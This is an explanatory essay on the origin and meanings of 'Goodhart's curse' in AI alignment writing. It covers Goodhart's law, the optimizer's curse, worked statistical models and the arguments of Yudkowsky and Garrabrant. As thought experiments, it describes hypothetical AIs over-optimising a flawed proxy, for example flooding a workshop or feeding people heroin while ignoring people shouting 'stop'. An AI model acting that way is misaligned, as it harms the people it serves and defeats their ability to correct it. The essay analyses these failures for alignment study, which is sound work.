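# The term "Goodhart's curse": its coining, spread and changes of meaning in writing on AI alignment

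## Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse before they were combined

Goodhart's curse is a term from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, coined it by joining two older names. Goodhart's law comes from monetary economics, and its popular form is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The optimizer's curse comes from decision analysis, which uses explicit probabilities and values to work through hard choices. The curse is that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value has probably overestimated it. In Goodhart's curse, a system that optimises a proxy, U, instead of the true value, V, tends to reach outcomes where U exceeds V. Here V is whatever the people setting the goal want, whether or not anyone can measure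 it.

Writers have used the term for three claims that are easy to run together:

- The overestimation claim: the chosen option's true value is lower than its proxy score.
- The shortfall claim: the chosen option's true value is lower than that of the best option available.
- The harm claim: beyond some point, optimising the proxy harder lowers the true value obtained.

An employer hires whoever scores highest on a test. The new hire may be less able than the score suggested, which is overestimation. Another applicant may have been better, which is a shortfall. Harm would mean that testing more applicants and requiring higher scores led the employer to hire worse staff than a less demanding search would have found. An employer who believes only that scores overestimate ability should lower expectations and carry on, but one who believes the search causes harm has a reason to stop searching.

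### Goodhart's sentence and its popular version

In the early 1970s central banks increasingly set targets for the money supply. They could not set inflation directly, so they tried to control it by steering a monetary aggregate (one of several measures of how much money an economy holds). Each country tended to pick the aggregate that had until then moved most steadily with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, later described this in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, which a central-banking blog reposted in 2018. The oil shock and the sharp inflation of 1973 and 1974 would have explained some deterioration, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown looked worst for exactly those aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets.

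At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that this fitted "Goodhart's Law", that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. By Goodhart's own account, this was a throwaway joke based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Goodhart contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy are a poor guide to the new one. The entry does give an explanation in hindsight, which overlaps with Lucas's, that people under control now have an incentive to adjust to the target. Goodhart adds that authorities who have announced a target want to show that they met it, so they may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others.

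The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the spread of auditing in British universities. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo point out in their glossary entry, *Goodhart's Law*, that her immediate subject was examination performance. The more everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the less that degree distinguishes one student from another. Strathern credited Keith Hoskin, who had written on accountability the year before, with calling this Goodhart's law.

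Goodhart's sentence is about a regularity, a relationship between two quantities such as money and income, while Strathern's mentions only a measure. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, argues that the omission matters because it turned a technical point about proxies into a general complaint about targets that someone in Goodhart's job could hardly have made. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. Similarly, a campaign to eliminate smallpox can count smallpox infections. In these cases U and V are the same thing, or nearly, and no relationship between them can collapse. Davies advises targeting what one cares about, as central banks have more or less done by moving to inflation targets. That seems right where one can measure what one cares about, though Davies grants that it does not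 stop people from gaming the system.

Neither wording includes the harm claim. Young (2025), in *Goodhart's Law or duck shoving*, describes a surgical department with a six-month limit on waiting times. When patients reach the limit, the department sends them back to the specialist for reassessment, which restarts their waiting time. The statistic looks excellent, but the patients still have not had their operations. The link between U and V has collapsed, as Goodhart's sentence would suggest, yet the gaming need not have left anyone worse off. A regularity can break because U rises while V stays the same, and V falls only if something else also goes wrong.

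### From the winner's curse to the optimizer's curse

The second idea, the optimizer's curse, starts from a problem in auctions. Suppose an item is worth the same to every bidder, nobody knows how much, and each bids an honest estimate. *Goodhart's Curse*, the article in which Yudkowsky introduced the term on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays, uses the example of an item worth $10. Each bidder is as likely to bid $2 too much as $2 too little, so each bid on its own is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. But the highest bid wins, and it probably came from someone who overestimated the item's value. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse. Similarly, when a contract goes to the lowest bidder, that bidder has probably underestimated the cost.

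James Smith and Robert Winkler, of Duke University's business school, extended the argument from rival bidders to a single decision-maker comparing options. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The observation was older, and their reference list includes a 1971 paper on competitive bidding from a petroleum journal and a 1974 note on apparent bias in revenue estimates for capital projects. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, recalls working independently with two co-authors on the same bias in decision trees. That work appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's paper, under the title "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", and gathered three citations in almost twenty years.

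Smith and Winkler consider a decision-maker who faces several options. Each option has a true value, by which they mean the figure that an analysis would produce given unlimited time, money and computing power. The decision-maker has only estimates, such as those from a $50,000 consulting study when the full analysis would cost millions. Each estimate is unbiased, and the decision-maker takes the option with the highest estimate.

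Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, works through their simplest case. Three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate is 0 plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate is above zero half the time. The highest of the three is above zero seven times in eight, because it falls below only when all three do, and it averages about 0.85. A decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate therefore expects about 0.85 on average and gets 0. The average disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. It keeps growing as options are added, but more and more slowly, and reaches about 2 with thirty.

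All the options in this example are worth the same, so the decision-maker could not have chosen better, and the only error is in overestimating the chosen option's value. Gelman likewise says of the curse in general that the forecast is too optimistic but the decision may be sound.

A shortfall appears once the options differ. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, with the same noise as before. The figures they first printed for this case were wrong, and in their 2007 correction they thank a consultant, Tim Nieman, for catching the error. On the corrected figures, the average disappointment falls from 0.85 when Δ is 0 to 0.54 when Δ is 1 and 0.07 when Δ is 3, while the chance of picking the truly best option rises from 0.33 to 0.73 to 0.98. These figures put rough bounds on the average shortfall. When Δ is 1, the decision-maker picks a worse option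 27% of the time, and that option's true value is at least 1 below the best, so the average shortfall is at least 0.27. When Δ is 3, errors are so rare that it cannot be much more than 0.12. The shortfall is therefore zero when the options are equal, which is where disappointment is greatest, and it rises and then falls as they move apart, while disappointment falls throughout.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) sets out the general proof in two steps. First, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, or the decision-maker would not have chosen it, and its true value is no higher. Its true value minus its estimate is therefore no greater than the same difference for the best option. Second, the difference for the best option averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the difference for the chosen option averages zero or less.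 It averages exactly zero only if the decision-maker is certain to pick the best option.

The proof doesn't require normal noise or independent errors, but the size of the effect does depend on whether the errors are independent. Suppose two options have equal true values, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision-maker will pick it. If the errors always move together, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the bias vanishes. Smith and Winkler thought positive correlation was likely in practice because, for instance, competing plans for the same oil field will share one estimate of how much oil it holds.

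### The three claims in the normal model

So far the true values have been fixed numbers. Letting them vary shows how the three claims behave in general. Suppose the proxy is U = V + D, where V is the true value and D is the error, and that V and D are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero. Let var denote the variance, the square of the standard deviation. How much true value should one expect from an option that scores u on the proxy?

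Consider the quantity V − bU, and choose the number b so that this quantity is uncorrelated with U. Since V and D are independent, the covariance of V with U is just var(V), and the variance of U is var(V) + var(D). The number required is therefore

b = var(V) / (var(V) + var(D)).

For variables that are jointly normal, as these are, being uncorrelated means being independent. Learning U then reveals nothing about V − bU, whose average remains zero. It follows that

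E[V | U = u] = u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(D)).

The left-hand side is the average true value of options that score u. The fraction b, between 0 and 1, is the share of the score that we can expect to be true value. If the true values and the errors are equally spread out, b is one half, so an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2.

Suppose someone searches n options and takes the one with the highest score. If V and D both have variance 1, the averages are as follows.

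| Options searched | Proxy score of chosen option | True value of chosen option | True value of best option | Overestimation | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.95 |

The overestimation claim holds, and the gap widens with optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the process selects for high scores (here, the number of options it searches). The shortfall claim also holds, because the search obtains on average √b times the best available value, about 71% of it in this case, however many options it covers.

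The harm claim fails. The true value of the chosen option rises with every row of the table because b is positive, so a higher U always predicts a higher V. This holds even for a very poor proxy. If the errors had a hundred times the variance of the true values, b would be 1/101 and searching would achieve very little, but it would still be better than choosing at random. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use essentially this model for the simplest way a proxy can fail. They note that the true value is predictably below a high score but still higher than it would be without the selection. Scores that exceed results are therefore evidence for the first two claims but not, so far, for the third.

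The failure of the harm claim depends on the assumption that every option's error comes from the same distribution. Arbital's article illustrates the optimizer's curse with an example in which that assumption is false. Five actions are each worth $10, and the estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are each worth −$20, and the estimates of those have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who considers only the first five will get $10. Someone who considers all ten will pick one of the bad actions roughly nine times in ten, because one of their estimates will usually be the highest. The wider search lowers the average result from $10 to about −$17. The harm claim holds here even though the errors are unbiased and normally distributed, because they are largest for the worst options. A wider search can also do harm when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values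 are much more common than under a normal distribution.

### What the Bayesian correction requires

Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy, which they regarded as a disciplined form of scepticism. The decision-maker first states a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before any estimates come in, and how accurate the estimates are. Once the estimates arrive, the decision-maker uses Bayes' rule to combine them with the prior into a revised distribution for each option's true value, then ranks the options by the averages of these distributions instead of by the raw estimates. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, brought the remedy to the readers of LessWrong, the discussion site where much of the later argument about Goodhart's curse took place.

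In the normal model, this means multiplying each score by b. The best of ten options scores 2.18 on average. The revision lowers this to 1.09, which is also what the decision-maker gets on average.

One reader of Muehlhauser's post objected that revising the estimates only produces a new set, and that picking the highest of these should bring the problem back. It does not. The raw estimates are right on average for a given true value, which the decision-maker never sees, whereas the revised ones are right on average for a given set of raw estimates, which the decision-maker has. Picking the highest revised estimate uses no information beyond the raw estimates, so it cannot introduce a new bias.

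The correction improves the forecast more than the choice. When all the estimates are equally noisy, multiplying every score by the same b leaves the ranking unchanged, so the decision-maker picks the same option, expects less from it, and suffers the same shortfall of 0.45. Only better information would reduce that shortfall. When some estimates are more reliable than others, the ranking can change. A commenter under Muehlhauser's post gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is correctly labelled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest reads 60. Someone who takes that label at face value expects 60 coins, gets 45 and passes up 50, so the overestimate is 15 and the shortfall is 5. A decision-maker who allows for the noise takes the box with the exact label. *Crossvalidation and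 the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that, given the right prior, the corrected choice is on average at least as good as the naive one.

Having the right prior is a demanding condition. To compute b, one has to know how widely the true values and the errors vary, and whether the errors are correlated. After setting out the remedy, Ben-Haim asks where these distributions are supposed to come from. Suppose the errors have three times the variance of the true values, but the decision-maker believes the two variances are equal. An option that scores 4 is then corrected to 2, although such options are worth 1 on average. A decision-maker who professes ignorance and adopts a very wide prior does worse still, since b is then close to 1 and the estimates barely change. Smith and Winkler suggested partly learning the prior from the estimates, by pulling each one towards a blend of the overall prior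 mean and the average of the estimates. This helps when the options are of a similar kind. Arbital's article is more pessimistic about very large searches, because they will tend to find whatever flaws the prior or the assumed variances contain.

Someone with two independent estimates of each option can make an unbiased forecast without a prior by choosing with the first estimate and forecasting with the second. The second estimate's errors still average zero because it played no part in the selection. People who build machine-learning models do this when they hold back test data. The choice is somewhat worse, however, because it uses only half the evidence.

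All these remedies, like the curse itself, assume that the estimates are of the right quantity. Smith and Winkler define V as the number on which the analysis would settle if it went on forever, so more study brings the estimate closer to V. A central bank in 1975, by contrast, could have had flawless figures for its chosen monetary aggregate, and the aggregate would still have stopped tracking inflation. A second, independent count of the money supply would only have confirmed the first. Goodhart's law covers that case but provides no statistical mechanism, so it can't be used to predict how large the gap between U and V will be, how the gap grows as one searches more options, or whether V will fall. Yudkowsky took the selection argument from the optimizer's curse and applied it to the gap Goodhart had noticed between a target and what the target was for.

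## How Yudkowsky coined the term on Arbital

The two ideas that Yudkowsky combined had already appeared separately on LessWrong. In 2010 a contributor described Goodhart's law as a problem in organisations. Managers want some outcome, G, that is hard to specify, so they set a simpler target, G*, that has so far correlated with G. Their subordinates then look for every possible way to reach G*. Those who care only about G* do better than those who also consider G, and eventually the correlation breaks down. The usual example is a Soviet factory that met its quota for the number of nails by making many tiny, useless ones.

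That account is entirely about incentives. Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, posted the following year, is about a decision-maker whose estimates of the right quantity are noisy, with no one trying to game the result. Neither post covers a machine that searches a huge range of options for the highest score on a measure that is slightly wrong.

### The argument before the name

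By 2016 Yudkowsky was using Arbital as a reference work on alignment. Each article named one foreseeable difficulty or proposal and linked to related articles, and readers could comment underneath. In *The AI Alignment Problem*, the notes to a talk at Stanford University that May, Yudkowsky (2016) refers readers to the site for several terms that were explained nowhere else.

One of these articles, *Goodness estimate biaser* (Yudkowsky, 2016), last updated on 9 July of that year, applies the optimizer's curse to AI. Yudkowsky uses the title term for anything likely to make an AI's plans turn out systematically worse than the AI estimated. The first example, from ordinary machine learning, is a model that has fitted the noise in its training data. It will do worse on new data, so its training score is biased upwards as a forecast. The next examples are the winner's curse and the optimizer's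 curse. Yudkowsky adds that if ten plans have precise estimates and another ten have noisy ones, choosing the highest estimate favours the noisy plans.

Yudkowsky then discusses "edge instantiation", his term for the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be an extreme one that the programmers would reject. He gives two reasons to expect trouble when an AI that has learned human values imperfectly looks for the outcome that scores highest on what it has learned. The first combines the optimizer's curse with the "fragility of value", the idea that an outcome can lose most of its worth by lacking just one thing people care about. Together, these imply that a search for the maximum will tend to magnify any gaps in what the AI learned. The second reason is that optimising some properties of the world is liable to push all the others to extreme values, which would destroy any part of human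 values that the AI had not learned.

Only the first of these reasons uses the optimizer's curse, since the second would apply even to an AI whose estimates had no noise. Yudkowsky presents both as causes of the same bias, so his July 2016 article already combined the statistical point with the broad warning, although it does not contain the words "Goodhart's curse".

### When the name appeared

The new name probably dates from between the summer of 2016 and September 2017. *Goodness estimate biaser* covers so much of the same ground that Yudkowsky would surely have used the term there, or at least linked to it, had it existed. In *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, the notes to a talk at New York University on 14 October 2016, Yudkowsky (2016) credits Smith and Winkler with the optimizer's curse and links to Arbital's articles on edge instantiation and two related problems,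 but not to one called "Goodhart's Curse", which would have belonged in that list. Notes of this kind are often hasty, so the omission suggests that the name dates from after mid-October but doesn't establish it.

The latest possible date for the Arbital article, 24 September 2017, is firmer. On that day the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a round-up of recent work that listed as new a forum post by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* (MIRI, 2017). Garrabrant calls the term a neologism of Yudkowsky's and quotes the definition from Arbital, so the article must already have existed. Worley, who consulted the article in July 2018, dates it to 2017 in the reference list of *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2019). This is the most direct evidence for the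 year, but Arbital articles could be revised at any time, so 2017 may be the year of the last revision before Worley consulted it.

The same caution applies to the article's wording. Garrabrant's quotation shows that the definition was in place by September 2017. The section on the conditions for the curse existed by 28 October 2017, when a reader's comment referred to it by title, but Yudkowsky may have added it after the article first appeared. LessWrong later took over the article along with others from Arbital. That text is therefore good evidence of what Yudkowsky meant by the term in its first year or so, but weaker evidence of the order in which its parts were written.

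### The definition and its wider gloss

In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky defines the curse as the result that "neutrally optimizing a proxy measure U of V seeks out upward divergence" of the proxy from the true value. The intended setting is value learning, in which an AI infers from data what people want. V is people's true values, and U is the utility function the AI learns, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. The AI looks for outcomes where U is as high as possible. "Neutrally" means without malice. Yudkowsky compares the AI to a genie that has no wish to harm its owner and is only looking for very large values of U. Outcomes with very large values of U are also unusually likely to be ones where U is higher than V.

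So far this is the optimizer's curse, with U as the estimate. The definition concerns the difference between U and V, and the outcome can be very good even when that difference is large. Suppose one plan has a U of 100 and a V of 60, while another has a U and V of 10. A search for high U picks the first plan, whose U exceeds its V by 40 but whose true value is six times that of the second. Yudkowsky correctly describes places where U − V is high as places where V is lower than U, but V can still be high there.

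Yudkowsky then restates the curse in a stronger form, writing that a powerful optimiser is very likely to "blow up" whatever people would consider a mistake in the definition of its utility function. A more capable AI searches more possibilities and so finds smaller loopholes. He considers this one of the main reasons to think that alignment is hard in the way that building rockets is hard, because enormous pressures break things that would hold up in gentler conditions.

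An example from outside the article shows how the two formulations differ. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the written version of a talk at Google by Nate Soares, then the institute's executive director, retells the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and gives it a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Mickey also cares about many other things, including a penalty of 10 if the workshop floods. Once the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it can still raise that probability slightly by fetching more water. All the extra pails together add less than 0.001 to the broom's expected utility, but if they flood the workshop, Mickey's utility falls from 1 to −9.

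The broom was right that the cauldron was full, and no estimate was too high. The damage came from something that U left out and that the broom's last, nearly worthless improvements to U also affected. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's general point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, a system that optimises it will often set the other variables to extreme values. This is the second reason Yudkowsky gave in July 2016. It doesn't follow from the optimizer's curse, and without it, or something like it, "U will exceed V" doesn't imply "errors will blow up".

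The talk's only reference to Goodhart's curse uses the term in the wider sense. In a footnote, MIRI recommends Yudkowsky's article for more on how a learned utility function could roughly match human values during training and then diverge catastrophically in situations nobody had anticipated.

### Ten actions with unequal noise

The article contains one case in which selection on noisy estimates is enough to do harm, the earlier example of five good actions ($10, with a standard deviation of $2) and five bad ones (−$20, with a standard deviation of $100). Yudkowsky writes only that the decision-maker is likely to pick a bad action, but his figures imply that this would happen about nine times in ten.

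The highest of the five precise estimates averages about $12.30 and doesn't vary much. To beat it, a bad action needs an upward error of about $32, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. Any one bad action has a 37% chance of that. The chance that all five fall short is 0.63 multiplied by itself five times, which is just under 10%. About nine times in ten, then, the decision-maker takes a bad action, and the average true value is

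0.1 × $10 + 0.9 × (−$20) = −$17.

Picking one of the ten at random would give −$5 on average. The next table shows what happens as the number of actions of each kind changes.

| Actions compared | Chance of taking a bad one | Average estimate of the action taken | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at random | 50% | −$5 | −$5.00 |
| 1 good, 1 bad | 38% | $37 | −$1.50 |
| 2 good, 2 bad | 61% | $58 | −$8.40 |
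| 5 good, 5 bad | 90% | $99 | −$17.10 |
| 10 good, 10 bad | 99% | $134 | −$19.70 |

A little comparison is better than none, since the good action beats a single bad one 62% of the time. After that, widening the search further makes the result worse while the estimates keep rising. This fits the claim that more searching does harm "beyond some point".

This happens because very high estimates mostly belong to bad actions. With equal numbers of good and bad actions, an estimate of exactly $10 almost certainly belongs to a good one, and actions with that estimate are worth about $9.40 on average. The average falls to $1 for an estimate of $15 and −$20 for an estimate of $20. The precise estimates of good actions almost never miss by the five standard deviations needed to reach $20, while the noisy estimates of bad actions easily reach it. In the earlier normal model, where every option's error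 came from the same distribution, a higher score always meant a higher expected value. Here, expected value rises with the score only up to about $10, and a wide search selects actions that score far above that.

The search does harm in this example because the worst actions are also the ones whose value is hardest to judge. If every estimate had a standard deviation of $2, the good actions would win almost every time. If every estimate had a standard deviation of $100, they would still win 63% of the time among ten actions, for an average value of about −$1, and comparing more actions of each kind would improve that result. If the two standard deviations were swapped, so that the good actions had the noisier estimates, the search would find a good action 99% of the time.

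For an AI with a learned utility function, Yudkowsky expects a search for high U to favour regions where the value learning "worked poorly or ran into a snag", which means the noise will be unequal. The premise also requires those regions to be worse than average, which would follow from fragility of value. If most unfamiliar outcomes lack something that people care about, the outcomes least like the training data will tend to be both the hardest to judge and the worst. This is plausible, but it depends on human values and the range of possible outcomes, and no theorem about selection implies it.

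Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction completely solves the problem with the ten actions if the decision-maker knows which estimates are noisy. Suppose the prior has the correct mean (−$5) and standard deviation ($15) for the ten true values. The correction keeps 98% of a precise estimate's distance from −$5 but only 2% of a noisy one's. The highest precise estimate stays at about $12, while a noisy estimate of $96, which is typical for the highest of five, shrinks to about −$3. A bad action would now be chosen only if its estimate were at least about $770, nearly eight standard deviations too high.

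The result depends on the assumed noise levels. A decision-maker who took all ten estimates to be equally noisy would leave the ranking unchanged and choose as badly as before. If the decision-maker realises that five of the estimates are noisier but puts their standard deviation at $20 when it is really $100, the correction keeps 36% of their distance from the prior mean, and a bad action is still chosen 79% of the time. It is easy to be wrong by a factor of five about how reliable one's estimates are in unfamiliar territory, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's worry that a very wide search will find the flaws in the correction itself.

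According to the Arbital article, someone can also reason safely about a large set of options if the estimates are very precise, if their errors mostly move together, or if the best options are ahead by more than the uncertainty. Yudkowsky also points out that a system can be exposed to the problem without listing its options one by one. Many AI systems improve a plan by gradient ascent, which means repeatedly making whatever small change raises the estimated value fastest. If the estimate is too high in some region, these changes lead there, so the system in effect selects for the error without ever comparing two complete plans.

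### From a wrong estimate to a wrong target

An obvious reply is to have the AI treat U as a mere estimate of V and improve it as it learns. Yudkowsky agrees that this is what anyone would want, and then asks what exactly the AI would be estimating. The programmers have to define that formally. Their formal definition is a third quantity, T, the target they specify in the hope that it means V, and U is the AI's current estimate of T. The overestimate then has two parts:

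U − V = (U − T) + (T − V).

As the AI learns more, U approaches T and the first part shrinks, but the second part does not shrink however much the AI learns, because it treats all its evidence as evidence about T. For the central banks of the 1970s, T was the money supply, and measuring it more accurately could not have restored its link with inflation.

Yudkowsky uses this distinction against the proposal to make an AI safe through moral uncertainty, in which the AI has a range of hypotheses about what is valuable and avoids actions that would be terrible under some of them. Suppose its programmers give it a particular definition of human values in terms of the human brain. While the AI knows little about brains, it is unsure what T implies and treats people's behaviour as evidence, so it takes account of a warning that killing the cat would be bad. Later it scans a brain in complete detail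 and resolves its uncertainty. Under its definition, the best outcome turns out to be feeding people heroin, since that is what their brains maximally want. People shouting "stop!" now tell it nothing new about T, so it doesn't stop.

T was wrong from the beginning, but until the AI learned more, its ignorance kept it away from the outcomes where T and V differed.

Making the uncertainty permanent would prevent the AI from ever getting strong evidence about T, so it couldn't learn from people's objections. An AI cautious enough never to underestimate the gap between T and V might never act at all. Yudkowsky suspects that its frustrated programmers would then switch the caution off in cases that looked safe, and so introduce a new definition with its own flaws.

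The argument shows that an AI's uncertainty about its target is a poor guide to whether the target is right, but it doesn't establish how bad the outcome will be when the target is wrong. Smith and Winkler could calculate an average disappointment because they had a probability distribution for the errors. T − V depends on what the programmers wrote, so it isn't a random error of that kind. In the heroin example, Yudkowsky chose a definition that ranks a dreadful outcome highest. A definition with a smaller flaw might lead to an outcome somewhat worse than it should have been but still very good.

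### The conditions Yudkowsky could not state

Near the end of the Arbital article, Yudkowsky concedes that the exact conditions for the curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way".

One example, which Yudkowsky credits to Garrabrant, essentially repeats the normal model, with a hidden quantity X as the true value and a visible quantity Y as the proxy. Choosing the highest Y is still the best way to get a high X, so the example contradicts any unqualified claim that optimising a proxy magnifies its errors.

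The other example is an AI trained to produce smiles (U) as a proxy for happiness (V). A universe full of molecule-sized smiley faces would score highest, but it would contain no happiness. Yet an AI that aimed at true happiness would also produce more smiles than there would otherwise have been, though perhaps only 10⁻³⁰ of the number possible. Pursuing V therefore raises U, while pursuing U to its limit reduces V to nothing. Yudkowsky takes this asymmetry as a hint towards the missing condition, and tentatively pictures U as a landscape with many peaks. The best outcome for V is on one of these peaks, and not by coincidence, but that peak is far from the highest, and the highest is low in V.

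The ten actions have the same asymmetry, although Yudkowsky does not connect them with this discussion. Someone who chose by true value would take a good action, whose estimate would average $10, well above the −$5 average for all ten, but choosing by estimate usually leads to a bad one. In the normal model, by contrast, high Y predicts high X and high X predicts high Y at every level. The harmless case differs from the harmful ones because its highest-scoring options are still better than average. A positive correlation across all options doesn't guarantee this. The smile example has no noise either, since every molecular smile is a smile by the AI's definition and the AI counts them correctly.

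*On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"* (Mind, 2017), the reader's comment of October 2017, attempts an answer. It suggests that the curse arises mainly when V depends on high-level features of the world, such as happiness, that are hard to maximise directly, and the AI judges those features with a neural network. An AI that can alter the world in a very large number of ways may then find a state that the network scores highly for the wrong reasons. Researchers already knew this effect from adversarial examples, which are inputs adjusted, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them. On this view, the two-dimensional normal example stays harmless because it has no spare dimensions to exploit. The explanation fits the smiley faces well and shows why a search would find bad outcomes with high scores. However, it is a comparison with a known failure rather than a derivation, so it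 gives no way to calculate when V starts to fall.

Mind also suggests that if the feature one cares about has an upper limit and the noise has none, the most promising data points will be the ones with the most noise. This is right about overestimation, because once V has reached its limit, any further rise in the score has to be error. But it doesn't follow that V falls. Suppose V is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1. A score of u then multiplies the odds that V is 1 by e raised to the power u − 0.5. Those odds are about 33 to 1 at a score of 4, and they keep rising with the score. Selecting hard on this proxy gets almost nothing but the better options, even though their scores are far too high. For selection to do harm, the noise would need some further property, such as being larger for the worse options.

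Yudkowsky names two lines of research that might help. One is mild optimisation, meaning designs that deliberately stop short of maximising the proxy. The other is to confine the AI to strategies or outcomes that resemble ones people have already approved, which keeps it out of most of the space where errors could lie. He warns that the curse may select for any loophole in the definition of "mild" or "conservative". He uses the same argument earlier in the article to dismiss moral uncertainty as a solution, and it could be made against any safeguard. The argument is only as strong as its assumption that a search will find whatever errors exist and make them matter, and Yudkowsky could not state the conditions under which this happens.

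### The claims in the original text

The definition, taken literally, is the overestimation claim. That claim can be proved under the assumptions of the optimizer's curse, and the article's account of auctions and noisy estimates supports it. Yudkowsky barely discusses the shortfall claim separately, perhaps because it is nearly trivial. A later post, *The reverse Goodhart problem*, classes it as a tautology because nothing increases V as much as maximising V does. The post contrasts it with the claim that strongly maximising a proxy eventually decreases V, which need not be true of an arbitrary proxy.

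That last claim is the harm claim, and Yudkowsky plainly makes it in his article too. It is what "blow up" means, and the rocket comparison, the heroin and the molecular smiles would be pointless without it. He presents it as a strong tendency and admits exceptions. He also supports it differently. In the example of the ten actions, harm follows from stated assumptions, but in the other cases he supplies a target whose maximum is already known to be terrible.

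Yudkowsky had arrived at the general warning by July 2016, before he named it, and the article that introduced the name presents the narrow statistical definition and the wide gloss as equivalent. The term therefore didn't start out narrow and later widen into a general warning. Anyone who cited the article afterwards could use the proof of overestimation as if it also proved harm.

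## Garrabrant's three levels and the taxonomy that replaced them, 2017 to 2019

Yudkowsky had left open the conditions under which Goodhart's curse applies. In *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, addressed the closely related question of how the curse works. The post first appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site for technical alignment research. LessWrong lists it under 30 December 2017, but MIRI had announced it that September.

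Garrabrant starts from Yudkowsky's definition and claims that the curse operates through three main mechanisms.

### Three mechanisms under one name

Level 1 is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be partly due to luck. The example is the normal model, where the highest score is an overestimate but still the best choice. Garrabrant then extends the point to proxies that merely correlate with V. Among a million points, the one with the highest U will on average have a lower V than a one-in-a-million V. In the normal model, its V is about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, while the highest V in the million is about 4.9 above. This is the shortfall claim, and it makes sense even where overestimation doesn't, for instance when U is a test score and V is years of good work.

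Level 2 is "optimizing away the correlation". U and V may go together on average but not everywhere, and a hard enough search for high U keeps only the points with the very highest scores. Suppose U is a whole number drawn at random from 0 to 1,000, and V is the remainder when U is divided by 1,000. The two are equal except when U is 1,000 and V is 0, so their correlation is 0.994. But anyone who draws enough numbers and keeps the highest will eventually end up with 1,000, where V is 0.

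| Numbers drawn | Average U of the highest | Average V of the highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 499 |
| 10 | 910 | 900 |
| 31 | 969 | 939 |
| 100 | 991 | 895 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 367 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | less than 1 |

This is the harm claim in its simplest form. Drawing about 31 numbers gives the best result, and drawing 1,000 numbers is worse than picking one at random, even though U keeps rising with more draws. U is known exactly, so there is no noise. The problem is also easy to miss, because a sample of 100 numbers has a 90% chance of not including the number 1,000, and someone who learned the relationship between U and V from such a sample would conclude that they were identical.

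The other example of Level 2 modifies the case that Yudkowsky, crediting Garrabrant, had described as harmless, in which two quantities are normally distributed and positively correlated. Garrabrant cuts the distribution off at a large circle around the centre, so that points outside it are impossible. At the point on the circle where U is highest, V must be zero. If the correlation is 0.5, both standard deviations are 1 and the circle has a radius of 5, points with a U of 3 have an average V of about 1.5, as they would without the circle. The average peaks at 1.8 when U is about 4, then falls to 1.5 at 4.5, 0.6 at 4.9 and 0 at 5.

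Fewer than one point in 40,000 has a U above 4, so only a very large search gets far enough to do harm. Even an unlimited search ends with a V of 0, the average for a random point, so it loses everything selection had gained but does no worse than not selecting. "Harm" can therefore mean different things even within Level 2, because in the whole-number example a V of 0 is the worst possible result.

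Garrabrant writes only that the region of very high U "could in principle" have very low V. If V were 2,000 when U is 1,000, the correlation would also fail there, but a wide search would do better than expected. Regression to the mean follows from the statistics, but concluding that extremes turn out badly requires a further premise about what extremes are like. Yudkowsky's premise was the fragility of value.

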